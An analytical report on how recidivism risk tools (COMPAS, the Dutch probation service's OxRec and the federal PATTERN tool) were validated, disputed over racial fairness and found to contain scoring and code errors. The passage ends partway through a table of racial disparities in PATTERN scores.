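Broward's sheriff wanted to relieve a crowded jail without building another, and paid about $22,000 a year for COMPAS. The first local validation came 28 months later. Blomberg, Bales and colleagues (2010), in *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument*, noted that there appeared to be no earlier research on whether COMPAS could predict missed court dates or new arrests before trial, the outcomes Broward had been using it to predict.

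The results for new arrests were good. Within 12 months of release, police had rearrested 18 percent of people rated low-risk, 38 percent of those rated medium and 61 percent of those rated high. Blomberg and colleagues did not report an AUC, but their tables contain enough data to calculate one from the three risk bands, using the same method as for Yolo County. The AUC is 0.69 at 12 months and 0.68 at six.

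The score for missing court did much worse. After 12 months, 8 percent of people with a score of 1 had missed a hearing, compared with 21 percent of those with a 7 and only 14 percent of those with a 10. Across the follow-up periods, 23 of 50 comparisons between scores did not show the expected rise in the rate, about as many as if the scores were in random order. Electronic monitoring may explain some of this, since Broward recommended it for people with high combined scores and it may have got them to court. Blomberg and colleagues nevertheless concluded that COMPAS had "high levels of accuracy" for all three outcomes, which isn't a fair description of their own table on missed hearings.

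They also found a problem that Broward could have fixed. Among people rated medium-risk, police rearrested 42 percent of the men within a year but 20 percent of the women, so a medium-risk woman was about as likely to be rearrested as a low-risk man. Northpointe sold a version of COMPAS for women, but Broward wasn't using it in 2010, and ProPublica found that the county still wasn't in 2016. The judge who handled most of the county's release hearings said that by then he hadn't relied on COMPAS for a couple of years.

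Unlike most agencies, New York had a research office and statewide databases of probation cases, criminal histories and COMPAS scores. Lansing began with 26,315 people who entered probation in 2009 and could use data on 62 percent of them. Within two years, police had rearrested 9 percent of those with a score of 1 and 64 percent of those with a score of 10, and the rate rose with each score in between. This is one of the better local validations in the record so far, though it came almost five years after full adoption.

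Lansing's calibration test is weaker than it looks. She reported that actual rearrest rates closely matched expected ones, but she obtained the expected rates by fitting a statistical curve to rearrests, apparently those of the same people. A curve fitted to the outcomes will usually be close to them. The test shows that risk rises smoothly with the score, but not that anyone could have predicted the rates in advance.

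Lansing found that the score substantially overestimated rearrest for people from their mid-forties onward and for some people convicted of traffic offenses, mostly drunk driving. The state promised to correct the problem with traffic offenses. She left out the violence score because it had changed in July 2010 and two years of follow-up data were not yet available. She also did not compare racial groups. A state spokeswoman told ProPublica that the study's purpose was only to see whether the tool suited New York's probation population.

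### Wisconsin and the missing study

Wisconsin's Department of Corrections chose COMPAS as its statewide tool in 2012 and attached the scores to the reports that judges read before sentencing. After seeing a high but unvalidated score for violence, a Wisconsin judge rejected a plea deal of a year in county jail for a man who had stolen a lawnmower, and gave him two years in state prison. On appeal, Brennan testified that he hadn't designed COMPAS for sentencing. The judge cut the term to 18 months and said he would probably have given that sentence without the score.

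Eric Loomis, another Wisconsin defendant, took the question to the state's highest court. He had pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, and the judge cited his high COMPAS scores, among other reasons, when ruling out probation. Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information and could not check the accuracy of a secret formula. His expert witness testified that judges didn't know whether COMPAS was comparing defendants with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

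In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. The justices reasoned that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers printed in his report and argue against the resulting score. This lets a defendant find errors in the inputs, but not in the formula that turns them into a score.

The court did limit what judges may do with the scores. They may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and a score can't be the deciding factor in whether a person can be supervised safely in the community. Any presentence report with COMPAS scores must also carry four cautions about accuracy:

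- the vendor has invoked its proprietary rights to withhold the weights and the scoring method;
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a validation for Wisconsin;
- some studies have raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk;
- risk tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.

The justices reviewed evidence from other states and found it mixed. A 2007 review for California's prison system found "no sound evidence" that COMPAS predicted recidivism among the state's prisoners, while a 2010 California study found an AUC of 0.70 for the general recidivism score. The court said it was "not in a position to evaluate or opine" on the reliability of such research and that places using risk tools "must ensure they have the capacity for maintaining those tools". Wisconsin had used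 COMPAS statewide for four years without showing that the state had this capacity.

The required warning is accurate, but it leaves evaluating the tool to judges, who are the least able to do it. A judge who learns that nobody has tested the tool in Wisconsin still has to decide how much to discount a score of 8, with nothing to base the discount on. A Wisconsin study was feasible, since people scored at the end of 2012 would have completed a two-year follow-up by the end of 2014. The state could also manage without the scores for a while, as it showed when it stopped putting them in presentence reports until the court had ruled.

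### Two definitions of fairness

Broward County had a local validation of COMPAS but still could not tell whether the tool was fair. ProPublica used Florida's open-records law to get the scores of everyone assessed in the county in 2013 and 2014, then matched them to court and jail records by name and date of birth. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method and gives results for 7,214 people. Among those with no new arrest within two years, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23 percent of white defendants, a disparity ProPublica called bias.

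Northpointe replied that the scores had "predictive parity", meaning that a given rating implied about the same risk regardless of race. ProPublica's own tables largely support this. Among people rated medium or high risk, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants were arrested again.

Both can be true at once. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, a tool flags some people in each as higher risk, and police later rearrest 50 people in group A and 30 in group B.

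| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 20 |
| Flagged and rearrested | 42 | 14 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 80 |
| Not flagged but rearrested | 8 | 16 |
| **Chance that a flagged person is rearrested** | 42 of 60, or 70% | 14 of 20, or 70% |
| **Chance that a person with no new arrest was flagged** | 18 of 50, or 36% | 6 of 70, or 9% |

This tool is fair by Northpointe's definition, since flagged people in either group have a 70 percent risk, but unfair by ProPublica's, because harmless people in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B. The agency could shrink that gap by setting a higher cutoff for group A. The people still flagged in group A would then be riskier than those flagged in group B, so the tool would no longer meet Northpointe's definition.

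This follows from arithmetic and would happen with almost any tool. Write p for the share of a group that is rearrested, v for the share of flagged people who are rearrested, and m for the share of rearrested people whom the tool failed to flag. Then

false alarm rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − v) ÷ v × (1 − m)

If a tool's flags are correct equally often for two groups and it misses the same share of reoffenders in each, but the groups have different recidivism rates, then its false alarm rates must differ, unless its flags are never wrong or it catches nobody. In ProPublica's data, the recidivism rate was 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. That difference alone would make the false alarm rate for Black defendants 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9.

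In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder from September 2016, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp reanalyzed ProPublica's data and sided with Northpointe's approach. Police had rearrested 73 percent of high-risk white defendants and 75 percent of high-risk Black defendants. Flores and colleagues objected that ProPublica had grouped medium-risk people with high-risk ones, but ProPublica had also tried counting only high scores, and the racial gap in false alarms widened. Their stronger objection is that the recidivism scores were built for people on probation or parole, not people awaiting trial. That criticism applies at least as much to Broward County, which was using the scores on people awaiting trial, though Flores and colleagues declined to discuss the county's choice.

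ProPublica made one substantial mistake. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that it had applied a cutoff date incorrectly, which inflated the two-year recidivism rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The error distorts ProPublica's figures for how often people with a given rating reoffend, and probably those of Flores and colleagues, who reused the data. It barely changes the false alarm rates on which ProPublica based its charge of bias.

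The dispute is mainly about which definition of fairness should count, and more data can't settle that. A judge who reads a score as a level of risk needs it to mean the same for everyone, while a defendant who would not have reoffended cares about the chance of a false alarm. Neither definition solves the problem that rearrests partly reflect where police look, so p itself may be biased. Broward's 2010 validation had compared rearrest rates by race within each risk level, which is close to Northpointe's test, but had not examined false alarms. In 2016 a sheriff's official said that the county would review ProPublica's findings. The county's tool had been validated, but choosing between the two incompatible standards of fairness was a policy decision that statisticians could not make for it.

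### Does it matter who runs the study?

Vendors and other developers often supply the evidence for their own tools. OxRec's developer did this for the Dutch probation service, and AI companies do it when they test their own models. In *Risk Assessment Instruments Validated and Implemented in Correctional Settings* (2013), Desmarais and Singh reviewed American research on 19 risk tools. In a passage that ProPublica quotes, they report that in most cases only one or two US studies had examined a tool's validity, and that these studies were frequently done by "the same people who developed the instrument".

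Developers may report higher accuracy for their own tools than other researchers do, a pattern called an authorship effect. COMPAS allows a rough test of this because people with very different interests have measured its accuracy.

| Study | Who ran it | AUC or equivalent for recidivism |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, national journal | Northpointe's founder and two colleagues | 0.68 |
| 2010, Broward | university, for the sheriff | 0.69 (calculated from risk bands) |
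| 2010, California prisons | study for the prison system | 0.70 |
| 2012, New York | state agency, with comments from Northpointe | 0.71 |
| 2016, Broward | ProPublica | 0.66 (0.64 with risk bands) |

The vendor's own figure is in the middle of the range. It comes from *Evaluating the Predictive Validity of the COMPAS Risk and Needs Assessment System* (Brennan, Dieterich and Ehret, 2009), which studied 2,328 people and judged COMPAS at least equal to other major tools. That claim looks reasonable, and on this evidence Northpointe did not exaggerate how well COMPAS ranks people. The vendor's figure is closer to each customer's result than the results of the two Broward studies, neither of them by the vendor, are to each other.

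Five studies of one tool can't rule out an authorship effect in general. They also followed different people for different lengths of time, so small differences mean little. Even if developers did get better results, the reasons could be innocent. Developers know the scoring rules, may train staff to follow them closely, and tend to test a tool on the kind of people it was made for. ProPublica's figure could be lower because it tested scores designed for probationers on people awaiting trial. Its matching by name also went wrong in nearly 4 percent of a sample of cases, which would tend to make any tool look less accurate. An agency should therefore give some weight to a developer's result, but its own overworked officers may not score people as carefully as the developer's staff did.

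Evaluators with no stake at all are also hard to find. New York's research office belonged to the agency that had helped develop the state's version of COMPAS. ProPublica disclosed that it had received money from the foundation behind the PSA, a rival tool. Lowenkamp, who defended COMPAS against ProPublica, had helped develop another pretrial risk tool.

Authorship may matter more for which questions get asked. Brennan and his colleagues compared accuracy by race and found 0.69 for white men and 0.67 for Black men, but they didn't check whether one group got more false alarms. Neither did Broward's and New York's evaluators in their two studies. Journalists whom the county hadn't hired were the first to publish that comparison for Broward, eight years after it started using the tool.

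Agencies that rely on summaries may not notice who wrote the research. Blomberg and colleagues cite *The LSI-R and the COMPAS* (Fass, Heilbrun and colleagues, 2008), a study of 975 men, as outside evidence that COMPAS predicts as well as its rivals. The Wisconsin Supreme Court cites the same study as evidence that COMPAS works better for white offenders than for Black ones. In *Tools for Safe and Smart Bail System Changes* (2023), a guide for policymakers, Petis notes that Broward's 2010 study had no AUC, then credits COMPAS with "good AUC results" from a "further study". Judging by the guide's links, that study appears to be Northpointe's reply to ProPublica.

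## The Dutch probation service and OxRec

The Dutch probation service chose OxRec, a tool with a published formula, and asked for it to be validated on Dutch people before starting to use it in 2018. None of the three COMPAS buyers had done either of these things. The software then applied the formula wrongly for seven years. The Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security discovered the error when it read the code for its first investigation of algorithms, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*.

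The probation service consists of three organizations: a foundation that works with people who have addictions, a branch of the Salvation Army, and Reclassering Nederland. Their officers advise prosecutors, judges and prisons on suspects and convicted people. They recommend conditions, such as treatment or a ban from certain places, that might make a new offense less likely.

### From thirteen answers to the courtroom

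OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, estimates a person's chance of committing any new offense, and of committing a violent one, within one year and within two. University of Oxford researchers published it in 2016, using data on 37,100 Swedish prisoners. The Dutch version has 13 items: sex, age, length of detention, current violent offense, earlier violent offenses, marital status, education, employment, income, a neighborhood score, alcohol misuse, drug misuse and mental health problems.

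Each answer raises or lowers a total. In the formula for violent offenses, being a woman subtracts 1.364 and misusing drugs adds 0.4117. The developers used Cox regression, a standard method that uses the total as an exponent, so these two numbers multiply a person's rate of violent reoffending by about 0.26 and 1.51. The software turns the result into a percentage and a label. For any new offense, a risk below 30 percent is low, 30 to 50 percent is medium, and above 50 percent is high. For violent offenses, the cutoffs are 10 and 30 percent.

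Officers have to complete OxRec for everyone they advise on. After gathering information on nine areas of the person's life, including housing, money and attitude, they enter the OxRec answers, see the result, and immediately have to record their own final judgment. They may depart from OxRec if they explain why, but the software puts OxRec's percentage and label in the report either way, and the report goes to the prosecutor or the court. The inspectorate found 97 published judgments that mention an OxRec estimate, but Dutch courts publish only some of their judgments. *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), a briefing note, lists pretrial detention among the decisions that probation advice can influence.

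Officers used OxRec about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024, and their final judgment matched its rating in 78 percent of cases. The match rate doesn't show how often the tool changed an officer's mind, since many might have reached the same view without it. But the service's training pushed officers toward OxRec's rating. A training podcast told them that their own judgment was as reliable as a coin toss. It also suggested that an officer who thought someone was medium-risk when OxRec rated them low-risk should check whether the score was only a point or two short of medium, and adjust the judgment accordingly. Officers whom the inspectorate interviewed reported giving OxRec as much weight as their own assessment, and some said it could settle a doubtful case.

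### The developer's validation

The Oxford team tested OxRec on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012. The AUC fell from 0.75 to 0.68, and the tool greatly overestimated how often they reoffended. The Dutch group had more drug misuse and more violent offenses than the Swedish prisoners but reoffended less. The developers published these poor results despite any general authorship effect, and acknowledged that differences in the people and the definitions might explain the weaker performance.

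The Swedish and Dutch definitions differed for 11 of the 13 items. In the Swedish data, a person counted as employed if they did at least four hours of paid work a month. Dutch officers also count volunteering and looking after children. OxRec's weight for employment is therefore based on the Swedish definition, but officers apply it to people who are employed under the Dutch one.

The developer corrected the overestimate by recalibrating the tool, multiplying everyone's predicted risk by a constant. This fixed the average but did not change the AUC, because everyone stayed in the same order. Raising the AUC would have required retraining the tool, estimating all the weights again from Dutch data. Nobody did this, so the weights are still based on Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009, although the service also scores suspects and people who have never been to prison.

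The Dutch version also leaves out two of the original items. The service dropped migration background because using it would have breached the constitution's ban on discrimination. The formula gives everyone 30.75 percent of the weight for a migration background, the share of the Swedish prisoners who had one. The developer had no Dutch data on severe mental illness, such as psychosis, so the formula treats everyone as not having it.

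Such shortcuts are normal when researchers test a tool on a whole group, but they cause errors when an officer scores one person. OxRec underestimates the risk of everyone with a psychotic illness, and the officer cannot enter the diagnosis. Retraining would have handled both omissions better because the other weights would have adjusted to the missing items.

Unlike Mono County, the Dutch probation service had no shortage of cases. Its officers complete more than 200 assessments in two days, a number that California's Judicial Council treated as too few to report. The inspectorate pointed out that the service could have retrained OxRec on the validation data in 2017, or later on the records it had collected since 2018.

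### Three faults in the code

The inspectorate compared the published formula with the service's program code, design documents and version history. It found three faults, all present since 2018:

- The software applied the prisoners' formula to people who had not been in prison, and the other formula to prisoners. This overstated the risk of non-prisoners and understated the risk of prisoners.
- It treated people who had spent less than six months in prison as non-prisoners.
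- It added 0.512 instead of 0.571 for drug misuse when estimating the risk of any new offense.

The swapped formulas caused most of the error. In a Cox model, the wrong drug weight lowers a person's estimated rate of reoffending by only about 6 percent, so someone with a correct risk of 40 percent would get about 38 percent.

The six-month error had no effect because the swap canceled it out. The software wrongly classed a person who had served four months as a non-prisoner, but it also used the prisoners' formula for non-prisoners, so that person still got the right one. Correcting only the swap would therefore give such people the wrong formula. In *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), its response to the inspection, the ministry told parliament that the service had made some adjustments and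 had repaired the swap in autumn 2025. It didn't mention a repair of the six-month rule. If that rule was still in place, repairing the swap improved OxRec's estimates for everyone else but made it underestimate the risk of people with short prison terms.

The developer's study could not have revealed any of these problems, because it tested the formula on records from 2011 and 2012, years before the service had the software. Even a careful and candid published validation cannot show whether the code in use computes the same formula.

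Testing the implementation with just one fictional prisoner and one fictional non-prisoner would have exposed the swap. The inspectorate found that the service had too few software tests to detect the faults. Nobody was in charge of the algorithms, and the people who understood them were spread across the three organizations.

Publishing the formula made the inspection possible but didn't lead anyone to check sooner. A defendant's expert could in principle have redone the calculation, since the probation report gave the percentage. Officers would have found this harder because their screens didn't show how much each answer contributed. The inspectorate had the code and people who could read it.

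### How many scores were wrong

To estimate the damage, the inspectorate generated every possible combination of answers, just over 2.9 million. It scored each one twice, once as the developer intended and once as the service's system did, and compared the risk labels.

| | Same label | Label too low | Label too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any new offense | 78.8% | 14.4% | 6.7% |
| Violent offense | 94.2% | 4.2% | 1.7% |

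The service's version underestimated the risk of any new offense in 75 percent of combinations, by an average of 4.9 percentage points. Where it overestimated the risk, the average error was 6.2 points, and some errors in each direction exceeded 15. Officers who followed the podcast's advice were therefore attending to gaps of one or two points in a score that was typically off by about five. The errors for violent offenses averaged about one point because the two formulas the software had swapped differ less for violence.

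The inspectorate does not describe weighting the combinations by how often they occur among real clients, so the 21 percent is a share of possible combinations, not of actual clients. Half of the combinations describe women, for example. Three of the four options for length of detention are six months or more, and the swap lowered the calculated risk for everyone in those groups, which may be the main reason most of the errors were underestimates. The service also advises on many people who have not been in prison, and the swap raised their calculated risk. If they make up most of the caseload, OxRec may have overstated risk more often than it understated it.

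The 21 percent includes deliberate omissions as well as programming errors. The inspectorate's correct version used migration background and severe mental illness, while the service's version left them out. Part of the measured error therefore comes from complying with the constitution. For someone who served four months and doesn't misuse drugs, the software used the right formula and weights, but the score still counts as wrong because of the omitted items. The inspectorate's statement that OxRec never produced a correct prediction depends on counting these omissions as errors.

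A score counts as "correct" here if it matches the intended formula, whether or not it matches what the person went on to do. The simulation also couldn't capture the effect of the 11 changed definitions. These limits don't excuse the swap, but they mean that 21 percent of 43,500 can't be taken as the number of people mislabeled each year.

According to Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), the swapped formulas led to a wrong risk estimate in "approximately a quarter" of recommendations. The Dutch text in Security Management's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* has the same wording, so this wasn't a translation error. The full inspection report contains no such figure. It may be a loose rounding of 21 percent, or the share of simulated combinations of answers in which at least one of the two labels was wrong,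 which must lie between 21 and 27 percent. Either way, the inspectorate had simulated combinations of answers, not recommendations, and the swap was only one of the causes of the errors.

### The warning in 2020

In 2020 Gijs van Dijck, a law professor, warned in a Dutch law journal that OxRec might lead to ethnic profiling. Some neighborhoods have many residents with a migration background, so the neighborhood score could partly stand in for ethnicity even though the service had removed migration background as a factor.

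The service replied that OxRec didn't include a question about ethnicity. A member of parliament asked whether anyone had tested the tool for indirect profiling and, if not, whether the government would. The minister for legal protection, Dekker (2020), answered that the neighborhood score selected people by socioeconomic status rather than by race or origin. But a measure of socioeconomic status can also be a proxy for ethnicity, and the inspectorate noted that neither the minister nor the service had explained why the neighborhood score wasn't one.

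The service also argued that the neighborhood score changed the estimated risk by only 0 to 2 percent on average. This suggests that any harm is small, but it also weakens the case for keeping the item. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards neighborhood and income as likely proxies for race or nationality. Under its standards, an agency may use such items only if, among other conditions, they substantially improve the tool and no reasonable alternative exists. Nobody had compared OxRec with a version that left out neighborhood and income.

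Five years after the warning, the service had taken no steps to measure, prevent or reduce possible discrimination. The inspectorate concluded that the current use of the two items was unlawful. But in answers published by Tweede Kamer (2026), the government accepted only that the items might discriminate indirectly. It added that their use could be justified under strict conditions and that the service would investigate. It remains unknown whether OxRec treats ethnic groups differently, since the inspectorate hadn't tested this either because its simulation contained no real people.

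The service had missed other legal checks. European privacy law required it to assess the privacy risks of profiling people, but its assessment covered the advisory process as a whole and didn't mention algorithms. It also believed that the EU's AI Act didn't apply to OxRec because the tool doesn't keep learning, but the Act doesn't require a system to do so. The inspectorate considers OxRec a high-risk AI system that must meet most of the Act's requirements from August 2030. Lawyers are still debating where classical statistics ends and AI begins, and *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening*, a 2026 article in a Dutch law journal, uses OxRec to explore the question.

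### The tools for sex offenses

For men suspected or convicted of sex offenses, officers also use up to three tools from a North American research group. The inspectorate found no errors in these tools' code, but there was little evidence that they work on Dutch probation clients, which is nearly the opposite of the problem with OxRec.

| Tool | What it covers | Uses a year | Dutch validation |
|---|---|---|---|
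| STATIC-99R | fixed facts, such as age and past convictions | about 1,500 | yes, on data from 1995–2002 |
| STABLE-2007 | traits that can change, such as impulsiveness | about 1,100 | none known |
| ACUTE-2007 | current warning signs, such as access to victims | about 400 | none known |

The STATIC-99R study found an AUC of 0.74, higher than OxRec's, but it covered prisoners and patients in institutions rather than the wider group that probation officers see. It didn't test calibration, so nobody knows whether Dutch men with a "high" score reoffend as often as the label implies. The probation service had not commissioned the study and had never validated any of the three tools itself.

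These tools add up whole-number points, and officers can see the points for each question. That probably helps keep the software accurate, because an officer can redo the sum. But the software doesn't compute the combined rating that the manuals require when officers use several of the tools together. It also shows the risk only as a label. On STATIC-99R, "high" begins at a 19.6 percent risk of a new sex offense, while OxRec's "high" begins at 30 percent for violence and 50 percent for any offense. An officer who reads the labels as equivalent will overestimate the risk of some of these men.

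### The pause

The inspectorate told the heads of the three organizations about its first findings in July 2025. The organizations stopped using OxRec on February 12, 2026, the day the inspection report came out. At the usual rate, officers would have used the tool about 25,000 times between those dates. A member of parliament asked about the delay in *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026). The state secretary, Van Bruggen, replied that the service had needed time to make new working arrangements and could not responsibly have paused its use of the tool sooner.

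Officers have kept advising during the pause. They make the same structured assessment without OxRec, and colleagues, such as a second officer, check their work. The pause may have made the work slower or less consistent, but the service managed without the scores despite its earlier warnings, as Wisconsin had with COMPAS.

The timing was odd because the service had already repaired the swap, so the version of OxRec it paused in February was probably more accurate than the one it had used for seven years. The better reasons for stopping then were the possible discrimination and that nobody had yet verified the whole program.

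The service intends to resume using OxRec after a full check of the software and an investigation of the neighborhood and income items. It has accepted all the inspectorate's recommendations, including periodic validation and retraining. When the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid described how the service would carry them out, it mentioned an evaluation protocol and an accountability document for each tool, but gave no plan or date for retraining OxRec on Dutch data. The ministry expected to update parliament on progress in autumn 2026.

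Struijs also asked how many violent offenders had been released early because of the errors. Van Bruggen answered that it was impossible to know afterward whether officers would have given different advice, let alone whether courts would have decided differently, because nobody can reconstruct a human judgment. That is true of the advice, but the service could still find out how many real people had been given the wrong label. If its records since 2018 are good enough for retraining, as the inspectorate assumed, they should be good enough to rerun old cases through the corrected software. The service could then also identify the cases in which a court had received the wrong label.

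## The US Justice Department and the PATTERN prison tool

The US Justice Department's Federal Bureau of Prisons uses a risk tool called PATTERN, the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs, to score everyone in its custody. The department has to review PATTERN every year, whereas Dutch officers had used OxRec for seven years before inspectors read its code. The department also has far more data and researchers than a California county.

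The First Step Act, a prison reform law signed in December 2018, requires the Attorney General to "review, validate, and release publicly" the assessment system each year, according to the National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021). Each review must include a statistical validation, a check that scores depend on things prisoners can change, and a search for "unwarranted disparities" in reoffending among prisoners with the same classification. The Attorney General must also reduce any disparities as far as possible, whereas California's SB 36 only requires agencies to measure bias. The Department of Justice's *The First Step Act of 2018* (2019), the report that launched PATTERN, lists a budget of $75 million for the whole Act in fiscal 2019.

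### What a score decides

Federal prisoners without a disqualifying offense can earn 10 days of credit toward early release for every 30 days of successful participation in approved programs. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) explains that people at minimum or low risk earn 15 days, provided their risk has not risen over two consecutive assessments. A low-risk prisoner who meets this condition can therefore earn about two months more credit per year of full participation than a medium-risk prisoner.

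PATTERN has separate formulas for men and women. For each sex, one formula predicts any rearrest or return to federal custody within three years of release, and another predicts a rearrest for violence. A prisoner's overall rating is the higher of the two results.

Under the current general formula, a 28-year-old man with a nonviolent offense, five criminal history points, a clean disciplinary record, no high school diploma and an untreated drug problem scores 44, with 28 points for his age and 16 for his criminal history. That puts him in the medium band, which runs from 40 to 54. He is already low-risk under the violence formula. If he earned a high school equivalency certificate (minus 2 points) and completed residential drug treatment (minus 4), his general score would drop to 38 and he would become low-risk. Turning 30 would by itself take off 7 points.

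Under the Act, scores are supposed to reflect progress in prison, and they partly do. Among men released in fiscal 2019, the general score fell by an average of 7.5 points between the first and last assessments, and aging accounted for about a third of that drop. Men whose risk category fell were also less likely to reoffend than men whose category stayed the same, though this doesn't prove that prison programs caused the difference.

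### A tool built in three months

The National Institute of Justice, the department's research agency, hired Grant Duwe, Zachary Hamilton and Alex Kigerl in April 2019 to develop PATTERN. The Act allowed 210 days from its signing, and a government shutdown had used up part of that time. The department released the tool in July.

*Tailoring to a mandate* (Hamilton, Duwe and colleagues, 2022) describes a sample of 222,970 people released between 2009 and 2015. The developers estimated PATTERN's weights on about two thirds of them and tested the tool on the rest. The AUCs were 0.77 to 0.80, high for a prison tool.

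The Act also created an Independent Review Committee of at least six experts to advise the Attorney General. The Department of Justice's *The First Step Act of 2018* (2020), an update to the launch report, calls the committee's input "critical". The developers ran many extra analyses to answer the committee's questions and adopted most of its recommendations. Version 1.2, which the Attorney General approved in January 2020, dropped two items that critics believed worsened racial disparities and gave credit for time since a prisoner's last disciplinary report. Prison staff began scoring people later that month.

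### What the reviewers found in the code

In August 2020 the institute hired Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, who had not been on the development team, to carry out the annual reviews. They obtained the developers' data and code and soon found mistakes that remained after public comment and the committee's questions.

Some of the problems were typing errors. The department had published the wrong points for three items and one wrong cutoff, and the Bureau of Prisons had copied these mistakes into its scoring sheets. On the violence formula for women, the longest criminal records added 20 points instead of 10. Medium risk began at 20 points, so a woman with such a record could reach that category before staff counted anything else.

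Other mistakes affected the weights themselves. The developers had counted enrolling in a program as completing it, and each day of work in the prison industries as a separate work program. They had also measured age and 11 other items at release, although staff have to score people at earlier assessments. When Hester and Labrecque corrected the data and re-estimated the formulas, 37 of the 60 weights changed.

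The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) reports that the Bureau's own researchers wrote a program to compute everyone's rating, and that its results differed from the ratings staff had worked out by hand for more than 20 percent of prisoners. Staff had entered only the final category into the computer, so the researchers had to pull paper files to find out why the ratings differed. Mistakes were most common on complicated items, such as counts of disciplinary reports and programs.

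These comparisons all use people who were in custody on November 28, 2020:

| Comparison | Prisoners whose risk category differed |
|---|---|
| Version 1.2 with and without the typing errors | 1,745 |
| Version 1.2 as used and a provisional rebuilt version | 14,170, or 11% |
| The same comparison, counting only moves across the line between low and medium | 5,478, or 4% |
| Staff's hand scores and the computer's scores | more than 20% |

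Of the 5,478 people placed on the wrong side of the cutoff that affects credits, 2,893 were rated too high and 2,585 too low. Hand scoring probably misclassified more people than the developers' mistakes did, and an agency that checked only the developers' statistics would have missed the hand-scoring errors.

The errors hardly showed in the AUC, which measures how well a tool ranks people by risk. For people released in 2014 and 2015, the AUCs were 0.77 to 0.79 for the flawed version and 0.75 to 0.78 for the rebuilt one, on slightly different data. The AUC can stay about the same even when more than a tenth of people change risk category.

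### How quickly the department fixed the errors

The first version of the January 2021 review committed the Bureau to reassessing all 14,170 people. The National Institute of Justice then revised the review and cut the number to the 1,745 affected by typing errors, because the Attorney General had not yet approved new weights. The Bureau was to finish those reassessments by the end of February 2021.

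In August 2021 the Bureau replaced hand scoring with software. Its technology office and its researchers checked the implementation thoroughly by writing their programs in different languages and adjusting both until they gave the same results. One mismatch remained in 2024. The Bureau scored people on a waiting list for high school equivalency classes as if they were enrolled, while the validated formula did not.

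The new weights took longer. The department adopted them with version 1.3 in April 2022, about a year and a half after the reviewers found the errors and more than two years after staff began using the tool.

This record supports the case for mandatory review. People from outside the development team reviewed the code within a year of the tool's first use, reported embarrassing mistakes in it and got them corrected. Nothing comparable happened with COMPAS in Wisconsin, where no law set a date for the first validation.

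The less favorable view is that federal prisoners had wrong ratings in the meantime. The department replied that nobody had lost time credits, because the pandemic had already prevented prisoners from completing programs. This is only a partial defense, because the Bureau also used PATTERN, among other factors, to choose whom to send to home confinement during the pandemic. A prisoner whose rating was too high could have lost a chance to leave prison during an outbreak. The January 2021 review doesn't estimate how often this happened.

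Annual review was also an inefficient way to catch some of these mistakes. Somebody could have found the typing errors before launch by comparing the scoring sheets with the developers' tables. The Act set a deadline for releasing the tool but left the independent review until afterward, and the rush probably made mistakes more likely.

### Four reviews

| Published | Who ran the test | Version | Released in fiscal years | People tested | AUC |
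|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | developers | original | 2014–15 | 73,701 | 0.77–0.80 |
| January 2020 | developers | 1.2 | 2014–15 | 73,701 | 0.77–0.79 |
| January 2021 | Hester and Labrecque | 1.2 | – | none, test postponed | – |
| December 2021 | Hester and Labrecque | 1.3 | 2014–17 | 155,061 | 0.75–0.79 |
| March 2023 | Hester and Labrecque | 1.3 | 2018 | 37,874 | 0.76–0.78 |
| August 2024 | Hester and Labrecque | 1.3 | 2019 | 40,293 | 0.75–0.78 |

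PATTERN ranks prisoners well by their risk of reoffending. Among men released in 2019, 10 percent of those rated minimum risk on the general formula reoffended within three years, compared with 31 percent at low risk, 59 percent at medium and 78 percent at high. The violence formulas have similar AUCs, but violent rearrests are rarer, so 68 percent of the men rated medium or high risk for violence were not rearrested for a violent offense.

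The AUCs in the table come from each person's last assessment before release. AUCs from the first assessment, when a prisoner starts earning credits, were lower, at 0.71 to 0.76 in the December 2021 review.

Hester and Labrecque began as outside evaluators, but they also estimated the weights for version 1.3, using the original developers' method. Every validation since then has tested a tool they helped to build. The Justice Department's library describes *Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment* (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2023) as the first external validation of PATTERN, although Gwinn also co-wrote the developers' paper. Nothing suggests that these ties made the results more favorable to the tool. The later reviews tested it on people whose records were not used to set the weights, and they reported growing racial disparities.

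### The disparities that remained

In January 2020 the department believed that PATTERN treated racial groups equally because its AUCs were similar for each group. Hester and Labrecque found that people from different groups with the same score often did not have the same chance of reoffending. The disparity was already present in the developers' data.

The table shows how many percentage points higher or lower each group's reoffending rate was than that of white people of the same sex with the same score. A minus sign means PATTERN overstates the group's risk relative to white people, and a plus sign means PATTERN understates it.

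| Group and outcome | 2014–15 | 2016 | 2017 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men, any offense | −0.5 | −2.1 | −3.0 | −6.6 |
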